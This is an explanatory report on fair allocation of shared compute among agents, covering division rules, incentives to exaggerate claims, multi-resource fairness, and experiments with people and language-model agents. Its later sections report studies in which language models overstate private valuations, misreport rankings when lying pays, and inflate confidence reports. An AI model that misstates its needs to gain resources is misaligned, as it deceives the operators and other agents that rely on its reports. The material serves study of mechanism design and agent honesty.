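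A rule can meet any two of the three goals. Applying equal awards in each round is efficient and strategy-proof, LendRecoup is efficient and credit fair, and giving every agent its own share each day is strategy-proof and credit fair but wastes hours. It is not known whether a rule that treats agents unequally could achieve all three. Rupert Freeman and others had already shown that when agents have some use for hours beyond their need, no efficient rule that decides round by round can be strategy-proof or guarantee that nobody loses by joining.

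Zahedi and Freeman also compared the rules on records of processor requests from a Google cluster in May 2011. They simulated 50 agents over 500 rounds of 15 minutes each, and set each agent's share equal to its average need. Under running totals and under Karma, about 36 percent of agents did worse than they would have alone, though the worst-off agent lost only about 4 percent. No agent did worse than alone under LendRecoup or separate equal awards. On a measure that compares the worst-off agent with a typical one, where higher scores mean more even outcomes, running totals scored 0.42, LendRecoup 0.26 and separate equal awards 0.08. All four rules are efficient, so they use the same number of hours and differ only in who gets them.

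### Spending credits on urgent rounds

The schemes so far use credits to record what agents lent and borrowed. An allocator can also let agents decide when to spend their credits. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), pairs of users drawn from a large population compete for a resource that only one of them can have. The user that yields gains points, and the user that takes the resource loses them. If users can choose how many points to bid, they can yield when their need is mild and save points for when it is urgent. A high bid is then some evidence of urgent need, because it leaves the bidder with fewer points to spend later.

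How much such credits protect an agent depends on how badly the others can behave. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, ITCS 2026) compares an agent's results with its *ideal utility*, the value it would get from having the resource in its favourite rounds, up to its fair share of them. Suppose A, B and C have equal shares and compete for the whole cluster each day for 300 days, and the value of a day to each agent varies at random. A's ideal utility is the value it would get from having the cluster on its 100 most valuable days.

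No rule can guarantee every agent its full ideal, because favourite days sometimes coincide. With three agents whose favourite days are independent, only about 70 percent of days are a favourite of at least one agent. That share falls towards about 63 percent as the number of agents grows, so no rule can promise every agent more than that fraction of its ideal in groups of every size, even if all the agents are honest.

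Lin and colleagues come very close to this limit with a simple procedure. Each agent starts with credits in proportion to its fair share, here 100 each. Every day, each agent either requests the cluster or does not, and the allocator picks a winner at random from those that did. If *k* agents made a request, the winner pays

(8/3) × *k*/(*k* + 1)

credits. That is 1.33 credits if it was the only one, 1.78 if there were two and 2 if there were three. An agent that has used up its credits can make no more requests. If A requests the cluster on its most valuable third of days, it is certain of 62.5 percent of its ideal utility in the long run, even if B and C work together against it. Earlier schemes in which agents bid credits guaranteed 50 percent and later 59.

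If the price is too low, B and C can afford to request the cluster every day and A keeps losing the draw, but if it is too high, A runs out of credits before its best days are over. At a scale factor of 8/3, A gets at least five eighths of its ideal in either case.

If all agents follow this safe strategy, however, they have credits left at the end, so each could gain by making more requests. Raising prices by about 2 percent removes that incentive when fair shares are equal. An agent that follows the strategy then gets about 63 percent of its ideal if the others follow it too, and at least 61 percent if they do not.

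An allocator can charge adjustable prices instead of handing out credits. To stay within a monthly energy budget, for example, a common method sets an internal price on energy, raises it when use runs ahead of the budget and lowers it when use falls behind. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) shows that agents can exploit this method by inflating or withholding demand now to change later prices. The paper's remedy combines payments that remove the immediate gain from lying, prices that stay fixed for long stretches, and occasional random rounds in which a false report is likely to hurt the agent that made it.

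Fixed prices also slow down the allocator's learning. With a standard method of updating them, the total loss over *T* rounds grows roughly as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. The allocator can reduce this to roughly the square root of *T*, close to the best possible rate with honest agents, by predicting what agents will use at each possible price. Ignoring constants, this reduces the loss over 10,000 rounds from about 460 to 100. However, the method requires actual payments, which a company may not want to impose on its own agents.

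### Agents that arrive one after another

Sometimes the allocator has to answer one agent before it hears from the next. Suppose C submits its claim in the morning, B at noon and A in the evening, and the allocator plans to grant 60 percent of every claim until the 120 hours run out. If all are honest, C gets 66 hours, B gets 36 and A gets 18. If C and B each claim 120, C gets 72 hours, B gets the remaining 48 and A gets nothing. When agents claim at the same time and all exaggerate, they end up with equal shares, but when they claim in turn, exaggeration by the earlier agents leaves less for the last one.

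Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, look for the best honest rules in this situation. The allocator has a fixed budget and knows how likely different needs are, but only the agent knows its actual need. An agent that needs *d* hours and gets *x* values them at

min(*x*, *d*) − *h* × max(0, *x* − *d*)

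where *h* is the *overage penalty*, the harm from each hour it cannot use. Unlike the charges on false claims discussed earlier, this penalty depends on the award. C can claim 120 hours and get 72 without paying anything, since it needs 110.

They prove that every rule that makes honesty the best strategy works like a menu. Before the agent makes its claim, the allocator fixes a set of possible awards, and the agent gets the one it likes best given its need. If the menu offers every amount up to some cap, the agent gets its need or the cap, whichever is smaller. The menu can also have gaps. If it offers only 20 or 60 hours, an agent with an overage penalty of 1 takes the 60 if it needs more than 40, while an agent with a penalty of 3 takes the 60 only if it needs more than 50.

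A simple cap for the running example is an equal share of the remaining hours among the agents not yet served. If A comes first, it takes 30 of the 40 hours offered, and B and C get 45 each, as under equal awards. If C comes first and A last, the cap is 40 throughout, and A leaves 10 hours unused. The allocator could have offered C more if it had known that A's need would be small, so the likely needs of later agents matter.

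Salamat and colleagues score a rule by the lowest fraction of any agent's need that it meets. With two agents, a cap is the best rule under which agents report honestly, if the overage penalty is small enough. With a large penalty, a menu with a gap can be better. In one example with a penalty of 10, the menu raises the score from about 0.35 to 0.37, because the penalty deters agents with small needs from taking the large award, and the allocator can reserve it for those that need it.

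They also simulated an allocator that uses the best rule for honest agents while the agents claim whatever suits them. Across 1,440 settings with three agents, this did the most harm when the budget was moderate. The average gap between honest and strategic claims was 36.4 percent when the budget covered 40 percent of expected needs, and 34.0 percent when it covered 60 percent, the same ratio as in the running example. If compute is very scarce, even the largest awards under the rule are small, so an agent gains little from a large claim. If compute is plentiful, everyone gets what they need anyway. In between, large claims receive enough compute to make exaggeration worthwhile, and too little remains to make up for it later.

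Switching to the best honest rule recovered only part of the loss. At the lowest overage penalty, the average gain was 12 percent when needs were fairly predictable and 8 percent when they varied widely. An honest rule cannot match awards to claims as closely as the allocator would like.

### Agents that do not know their need

All of these rules assume that an agent knows how many hours it needs, but often it knows only what it wants to achieve. In *Online Learning Demands in Max-min Fairness*, Kandasamy, Sela and colleagues (2020) therefore have the allocator estimate each agent's needs. Each agent names a target once, such as answering 95 percent of queries on time. At the start of each round it reports its workload, such as the number of queries, and after the round it reports how well it did. The allocator uses these reports to learn how much compute the agent needs per query. It multiplies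 that amount by the workload and uses the result as the agent's claim under equal awards.

The allocator estimates each agent's needs at the upper end of what the evidence allows, so agents don't need to pad their reports to guard against an underestimate. However, some agents get hours they don't need until the estimates improve.

How fast the estimates improve depends on how strictly the allocator requires honest reports. Suppose C's workload is constant and its true need is 110 hours, but the allocator knows only that the need is at most 120. The quickest method is to halve the range with each trial. The allocator tries 60, 90 and 105 hours, which are too few, and then 112.5, which is enough. After four trials, the estimate is within 2.5 hours of the true need. But C's reports determine what the allocator tries next, so C could falsely report failure to get more hours in the next trial.

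A strictly strategy-proof version instead follows a fixed list, whatever the agent reports: 60, 30, 90, 15, 45, 75, 105 and so on. It reaches 112.5 only on the fifteenth trial. C can no longer influence its trials. Falsely reporting failure can only raise its estimated need, and under equal awards a higher estimate gives C no extra hours it can use.

If reports contain no random error, the compute lost with the fixed list grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds. With halving it grows only with the logarithm, and agents can gain a little by lying, though the gain per round shrinks towards zero. If lying is not a concern, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. Kandasamy and colleagues note that this condition can be realistic inside an organisation where managers set the targets and a monitoring system measures workload and performance directly.

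Learning what agents need also conflicts with fairness for a while. To find out that A needs only 30 hours, the allocator has to try smaller amounts, and some of those trials will leave A short. When performance varies randomly, the allocator can never be confident that an agent has met its target if the agent's results reach the target exactly at its need and then stay flat. The estimate of its need will settle only if results keep improving, at least slightly, as awards rise above that need.

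At first, the allocator cannot tell an honest mistake from a deliberate exaggeration. If A claims 60 hours instead of 30, the equal awards rule gives each agent 40, whatever A's reason. Later rounds can reveal the difference. An agent that misjudged its need has 10 hours left over and can lower its next claim, and it will sometimes claim too little as well as too much. An agent that exaggerates on purpose has no reason to correct itself. But if it uses the extra hours for other work, the allocator sees all 40 hours used and might conclude that the agent needed them. The allocator learns more by measuring results against a target than by measuring use, provided the agent cannot inflate the workload or choose a target that suits it. Claims that are too low do not prove honesty, since an agent may understate its need on purpose when the allocator counts past use.

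### Several resources at once

A job needs memory and network bandwidth as well as GPU time, and agents need them in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends equal awards to this case. An agent's dominant share is the largest fraction it uses of any resource's total supply, and that resource is its *dominant resource*. The rule makes dominant shares as equal as possible without giving any agent more than it claims, and gives each agent its other resources in the proportions it asked for.

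Suppose a cluster has 120 GPU-hours, 240 units of memory and 100 units of bandwidth, and two agents want to run as many jobs as they can:

| | GPU-hours per job | Memory per job | Bandwidth per job | Dominant resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-heavy agent | 1 | 4 | 1 | memory |
| GPU-heavy agent | 2 | 1 | 1 | GPU time |

Each job uses one sixtieth of its agent's dominant resource, so equal dominant shares mean equal numbers of jobs. GPU time runs out first, when each agent is running 40 jobs. One agent then has two thirds of the memory, and the other has two thirds of the GPU time. If the allocator had split every resource in half, each agent could have run only 30 jobs.

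In a single round, an agent cannot gain by misstating its needs under this rule. If the memory-heavy agent says that each job takes 6 units of memory, its dominant share appears to grow faster than it really does, and the agent gets enough for only 30 jobs. Exaggerating its GPU time to 2 hours per job has the same result. If it understates its memory need as 3 units per job, it gets a bundle meant for 48 jobs, but the 144 units of memory in that bundle are enough for only 36.

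This reasoning assumes that each agent needs resources in fixed proportions. Dolev, Feitelson and colleagues (2011) make the same assumption for a rival rule in *No Justified Complaints*, and point out that the assumption excludes agents that can replace one resource with another, for example by compressing data to save bandwidth. Under their rule, every agent gets either all it asks for or at least its entitlement of some resource that has run out. With equal entitlements, the only such division in the example gives the memory-heavy agent about 51 jobs and the GPU-heavy agent about 34. This division uses up both GPU time and memory, whereas dominant resource fairness leaves 40 units of memory idle. But the GPU-heavy agent can gain by lying. If it claims to need 2 units of memory per job instead of 1, both agents get 40 jobs.

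When needs change from day to day, an allocator can equalise running totals of dominant shares, just as it can with hours. Fikioris and colleagues show that this creates much larger incentives to lie than with a single resource. If memory is the bottleneck and the memory-heavy agent gives up 1 percent of the memory, the GPU-heavy agent can raise its dominant share by 4 percentage points, because it uses little memory relative to GPU time. The allocator then treats the GPU-heavy agent as far ahead and lets the memory-heavy agent catch up, perhaps on a day when GPU time is the bottleneck.

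An agent can raise its total by misreporting to at most 1 + *ρ* times its honest total. Each agent's use of a resource is measured relative to its dominant resource, and *ρ* is the largest ratio between this agent's relative use of any resource and another agent's. In the example, *ρ* is 4 for the memory-heavy agent and 2 for the GPU-heavy one, so the limits are five and three times the honest total, compared with one and a half times for a single resource. Even with two resources, the gain can come arbitrarily close to the limit for some sets of needs.

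As with a single resource, the agent gains by claiming too little, as long as every agent uses some of every resource. If some agents use none of a resource, such as bandwidth, the agent can also gain by claiming too much, and the possible gain grows with the number of resources.

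## What people and language models do when they can inflate claims

Users of real clusters have also misreported what they need. Ghodsi and colleagues, who proposed dominant resource fairness, describe a Yahoo data centre that ran jobs in two phases, map and reduce, with separate slots for each. One user noticed that map slots were scarce and wrote his jobs so that the reduce phase did the work of both. Another company gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee to keep them busy. It soon found users adding infinite loops to their code to make the machines look busy.

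These cases show that some users game schedulers, but not how many do. Requests that exceed later use are weak evidence of gaming, because a user may not know how long a job will take or may want a safety margin. Suppose A expects to need 30 hours but might need 40, and would lose all its work if it ran out of time. It should claim 40 even if no other agent wants the cluster. A claim that changes with the division rule while the need stays the same is stronger evidence of gaming. Experimenters can look for this in a laboratory, where they set both the rule and each participant's need.

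### People under three division rules

*Ordering Behavior and the Impact of Allocation Mechanisms* (Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz, 2021) compares the proportional rule, the uniform rule (equal awards) and the linear rule (equal losses). Participants at two Dutch universities played retailers ordering from a shared warehouse. They knew their own demand and lost profit if they received too little stock or more than they could sell.

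In a summary for the Zaragoza Logistics Center, Gürbüz gives an example in which two retailers order 80 and 40 units from a warehouse that has 100. If the smaller retailer needs 40 but orders 60, it gets 43 units instead of 33 under the proportional rule, and 40 instead of 30 under the linear rule. Under the uniform rule it gets 50 instead of 40, but it cannot sell the extra 10.

Participants ordered exactly what they needed 45 percent of the time under the uniform rule and less than 10 percent of the time under the other two. Their false orders were closest to what they needed under the uniform rule and furthest from it under the linear rule, where a retailer has to exaggerate most to get what it needs, as A does in the running example.

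Under the uniform rule, 55 percent of orders were false, even though false orders could not help anyone. Under the other rules, more than 90 percent were false. The difference of at least 35 percentage points roughly measures how much false ordering the incentive to exaggerate caused. The remaining false orders look more like caution or confusion. According to Gürbüz, participants changed their orders under every rule when they feared a shortage or a surplus, and they reacted mostly to the gap between their latest order and what they received.

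Participants were also bad at lying when it could be profitable. Spiliotopoulou and colleagues found that misstated orders reduced retailers' own profits under all three rules. Orders drifted further from the truth over time as participants learned that others were exaggerating too.

The result may overstate how well equal awards would work for compute, because unsold stock reduced a retailer's profit, while an agent may lose nothing from idle hours. Spiliotopoulou and colleagues also tested a *tailored uniform* rule, which lets awards differ more between retailers but still gives them no reason to misstate their orders. Participants were about as honest under this rule as under the uniform rule, and it divided the stock more efficiently when retailers' demands differed.

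Other experiments suggest that people exaggerate less than the Nash equilibrium predicts. Chen, Su and Zhao (2012), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, paid participants to play two retailers under the proportional rule. Participants ordered more than they needed, but by much less than in the equilibrium. The data better fitted a model in which people make mistakes and are unsure what their rival will do. Participants became more rational with practice, but may never have reached the equilibrium.

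Moderate exaggeration can still do much of the harm that claiming the ceiling would. If A, B and C each go only halfway from their needs to the ceiling, they claim 75, 90 and 115 hours, and the proportional rule gives them 32.1, 38.6 and 49.3. This is 64 percent of the way from the honest division of 18, 36 and 66 to equal shares of 40.

Cui and Zhang, in *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games*, explain the orders by how many steps ahead people think. One retailer may expect the others to order honestly, while another expects them to exaggerate and so exaggerates more. Their experiment confirmed that retailers order more when there are fewer of them or when capacity is smaller, and that as a retailer becomes more strategically sophisticated, its profits first rise and then fall. In the running example, A can get more compute than it needs under the proportional rule if it expects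 B and C to exaggerate but they report honestly.

### Mistakes under an honest rule

The laboratory test of the uniform rule by Brown and colleagues gives a clearer picture of mistakes. Their 160 participants divided 20 units in pairs over 12 rounds, with a new partner each round. Each participant had an ideal amount, which the partner could see, and lost one point for every unit above or below it. The experimenters tried four procedures for reaching the uniform division:

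| Procedure | Participants | Pairs that reached the uniform division | Share of highest possible earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report at once | 52 | 49% | 93% |
| One reports after seeing the other's report | 38 | 54% | 94% |
| Awards move step by step until someone stops | 46 | 44% | 91% |
| Both see each other's tentative reports live | 24 | 74% | 97% |

The step-by-step procedure was supposed to be the easiest, because participants can see that moving towards their ideal amount is best without working out what their partner might do. But it did no better than asking both participants to report at the same time.

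In some rounds the ideal amounts were 4 and 16, which add up to exactly 20. Honest reports would have given both participants everything they wanted, so neither could gain by lying. Even so, only 27 percent of pairs reached that division when both reported at once, compared with 58 percent with live feedback.

Part of the problem was that the procedures handed out all 20 units even if participants asked for less, so a pair could get stuck at 10 units each. An allocator could leave unclaimed hours idle. It could also show agents their provisional awards before claims become binding, which takes little effort and was the only change that helped much in the experiment.

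### Reluctance to lie

Many people claim less than they could, even when lying pays and nobody can catch them. In *Cheating on a Budget*, Ruffle and Zhang (2026) put 412 participants in groups of four and had each roll a die in private. Participants were entitled to the number of dollars they rolled, but could claim any amount from one to six. Honest claims add up to 14 dollars per group on average.

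In one version the budget was 24 dollars, enough to pay everyone the maximum, so a participant who cared only about money would always have claimed six dollars. Groups whose members claimed at the same time asked for an average of about 18 dollars a round over six rounds, less than half of the way from the honest total to the maximum. High claims carried no risk, so participants probably held back because they disliked lying.

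In another version the budget was 17 dollars. If claims exceeded it, the computer picked members at random to receive nothing until the remaining claims fit the budget. The equilibrium total is 23 dollars, but groups again claimed only about 17. Fear of receiving nothing seems to be part of the reason, because participants who described themselves as more willing to take risks claimed more. Under the proportional, equal-awards and Talmud rules, a large claim never leaves an agent with nothing, so this fear would not restrain claims.

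Ruffle and Zhang also report that average individual claims rose from 3.75 to 4.14 dollars after a round within the budget. After a round over the budget, the members who had kept their money lowered their claims from 4.89 to 4.59 dollars. Ruffle and Zhang interpret these changes as a response to the threat of exclusion, but some of the change would happen anyway because groups that stay within the budget tend to have rolled low numbers, and their next rolls will usually be higher.

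When participants claimed in turn from the 17 dollars, the first three claimed between 4.3 and 4.9 dollars on average and the last claimed about 3.1. The last participant's position resembles A's when C and B claim first. In 33 of the 185 rounds that left the last participant between one and five dollars, that participant claimed more than was left and so got nothing. Ruffle and Zhang interpreted these claims as a protest because confusion did not explain them.

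With the larger budget, participants who could see earlier claims asked for about 20 dollars per group, compared with 18 for those who claimed simultaneously. Seeing a large claim apparently made it easier to submit one too. Showing agents one another's claims is therefore risky when the rule rewards exaggeration, although live feedback helped Brown and colleagues' participants under a rule without that incentive.

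### Language models and proportional shares

Language models don't necessarily share people's reluctance to lie, and they can calculate a profitable claim faster. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) reports the closest test to a compute claim. Two copies of a model split 100 tokens after three rounds of discussion. Each copy had a private valuation and stated a number, which could be false. Each copy's share was proportional to its stated number, as under the proportional rule.

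The experimenters ran 5,400 of these games with six models. They varied the gap between the two valuations, the penalty for a misstatement (0, 80 or 250 points), and the instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to allowing it. A statement counted as a lie if it exceeded the true valuation by more than 10 percent. A lie could never gain a model more than 100 tokens, so the highest penalty always made lying a bad choice.

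The penalty affected the rate of lying 2.2 times as much as the instructions did, and the gap between valuations had little effect. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, lied less as the penalty rose. Llama, the only other model tested, barely responded to it. An allocator therefore cannot assume that penalties for false claims will deter every agent, because some may not take them into account.

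The models also differed in the size of their lies. Only 6 percent of Claude's overstatements exceeded 200 points, compared with 76 to 100 percent for the other reasoning models. The penalty was the same for a lie of any size, so a model that lied had no incentive to keep the lie small. A penalty for each overstated hour would create that incentive.

A model's honesty in other tasks doesn't reliably predict its honesty about compute. Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how often they manipulated others in each of five settings and found almost no correlation between the rankings (0.055 on average). The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling products. In a game about contributing to a common pool, instructions affected behaviour about three times as much as incentives did, whereas in the token game incentives had the larger effect.

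*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which reports experiments on groups of agents, concludes that warnings in the prompt are often not enough to prevent harmful behaviour. It recommends building audits and incentives for honest reporting into the system instead. The token game supports this for claims under a proportional rule, at least for models that respond to penalties.

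The tokens had no use outside the game, so the models pursued them only because the prompt said to. An agent that needs GPU-hours to finish its job has a reason to seek them even if nobody mentions a payoff. It is hard to say whether that makes it more or less likely to exaggerate. It might try harder to get the hours, but it might also never recognize that the rule rewards a false claim.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied a proportional rule under which agents pay for what they claim. Each agent submits a bid *x<sub>i</sub>*, receives a share of the resource in proportion to it, and ends up with

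*V* × *x<sub>i</sub>* / (sum of all bids) − *x<sub>i</sub>*

where *V* is the value of the whole resource to that agent. If two agents each value it at 2, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium, and each gets half the resource and a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, they still get half each, but their profits rise to 0.9.

Agents based on Gemini Pro converged to the equilibrium when prompted to maximise their profit in the current round only. When they were instead given ten rounds, told that lower bids would save them all money, and advised to bid low as a signal, they cut their bids and eventually reached the outcome that was best for the pair. Since the prompt described the strategy, this result is stronger evidence of their ability to follow advice than of what they would do without it.

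When several agents played and each saw only the total of the bids, their behaviour became somewhat erratic, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their best bids. An allocator that publishes only total claims might therefore receive less stable claims than the theory implies.

Agents that must use compute to prove their claims are likely to look for ways to save it by agreeing to claim less. Suppose proof takes 0.1 of an hour for every hour claimed, and three agents each receive 40 hours whether they all claim 120 or all claim 40. Proof takes 36 hours in total if they claim 120, but only 12 if they claim 40. If claims use up no compute, agreeing on lower ones saves nothing, and any hour one agent gains comes from another. The cooperation that Yao and colleagues observed is then less likely, because it depended on the agents knowing that they could all gain.

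### Whether models lie only when it pays

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares assignment procedures that reward false reports with procedures that do not. Agents based on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked five places, such as jobs or schools, and a fixed procedure assigned each of five applicants to one of them. All agents knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. The experiment included 100 trials for every combination of procedure, model, setting and set of preferences.

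Under *random serial dictatorship*, applicants choose places in a random order, so ranking the places honestly is always best. The models did so in 99 to 100 percent of cases. In earlier experiments with different instructions, people did so in 40 to 60 percent of cases. Under *deferred acceptance*, each place keeps the best applicant so far and can replace that applicant if a better one applies. Honesty is again the best strategy for applicants. The models were honest 95 percent of the time, and people about 55 percent of the time with the same preferences and similar instructions.

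Under the *Boston* procedure, every acceptance is final, so an applicant that misses its first choice may find its second already taken. It can do better by ranking a less popular place first. The models often did this, and those that misreported usually got a place they liked at least as much as the one they would have got by reporting honestly. They therefore lied or told the truth depending on which served them better. If they behaved the same way with compute, satiable agents would be honest under equal awards and exaggerate under the proportional rule.

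The pattern was weaker under more complicated procedures. *Top trading cycles* lets applicants trade their priorities and gives them no reason to lie, yet Gemini was mostly honest only 70 to 90 percent of the time. Under a modified version of deferred acceptance, lying occasionally helps, but many of the models' lies left them worse off. The equal-awards rule can be explained in one sentence, which should help. TAL-1/*n* with charges for true and false hours is much harder to follow, so agents might make more mistakes.

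Familiarity with the procedures may also have helped. Some agents named the procedures and their best strategies in their reasoning, although the prompts had not. Agents may also know equal awards as max-min fairness, but they could not have already learned the best strategy for a rule that an operator has just invented. Honesty also varied with the setting, although the rules were the same. Averaged over all the procedures, the models were honest 58 percent of the time when the places were jobs and 62 percent when they were schools or nurseries.

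With only five places there are few possible rankings, whereas an agent can inflate a compute claim by one hour or by 90. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested bids, which are closer to claims. Under a procedure that makes honesty the best strategy, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its true value of 90 in all 30 winning bids. The older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 1 of 30.

That gap makes the smaller model look more dishonest than it was. Its bids ranged from 75 to 100 but averaged less than one unit below the true value, and the procedure still chose the efficient outcome every time. An allocator could tolerate such errors if they were not all overstatements. The first run of the experiment was also misleading, because the program that read the bids took the first number in each answer, which was sometimes a step number from the model's reasoning.

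A constant exaggeration might also do little harm. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight models played an adviser that knows a number and wants the listener to act on a somewhat higher one. In the standard economic theory of such advice, the adviser reveals only a range that contains the number, because the listener would not trust anything more precise. By default, the models instead announced that higher number. A listener who knows the size of the exaggeration can subtract it to recover the true number. If A, B and C each added exactly 10 hours to their needs, an allocator that knew this could subtract the 10 hours from each claim.

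The reasoning models were able to work out the exact ranges when the prompt told them how many there should be, which the other models never did. The strongest reasoning model sent the right range in 84 to 99 percent of its messages. Vagueness would not have helped the models in this game, so their openness is weak evidence of what they would do where a lie is harder to see through and would benefit them. The Boston results, and the inflated confidence reports in the audited-scoring tests by Zhou and colleagues, suggest that models do take such opportunities.

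### Models that misjudge what they need

A model that doesn't inflate its claims can still misjudge how much compute it needs. *R^3-Bench* (2026) gave six models sets of six problems, with a single compute budget for each set. It also ran each problem separately to find out which ones each model could solve and how much compute it needed. When compute was moderately scarce and the models had no tools, three of the six would have done better by splitting the budget equally among the problems than they did with their own allocations.

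When the budget was very tight, the models most often failed on solvable problems because they had used up the budget on other problems. When it was less tight, they more often stopped after partial progress. They misjudged how to use their compute even though they had no rival to deceive. If such an agent claimed too many hours by mistake, a penalty for overstated hours would treat the mistake as a lie and would not teach the agent how many hours its job needs.

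Errors are especially harmful when many agents share them. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly decide whether to request a limited shared capacity. The agents saw patterns in chance results from the last five to ten rounds. For example, they assumed that capacity would stay free because it had been free twice. Agents with different assigned personalities still reasoned alike, so they tended to request capacity at the same time and overload the system. A simple program that decided at random whether to request capacity, with a probability matched to the capacity available, was a strong benchmark because its requests were unpredictable and did not bunch together.

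The same could happen with compute claims if all the agents run on one model. Suppose A, B and C each misjudge their needs by 20 hours. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the total will typically be off by about 35 hours. If all three overestimate, the total will be 60 hours too high. An operator that buys machines to match the claims would then buy too many, even though no agent had tried to deceive it.
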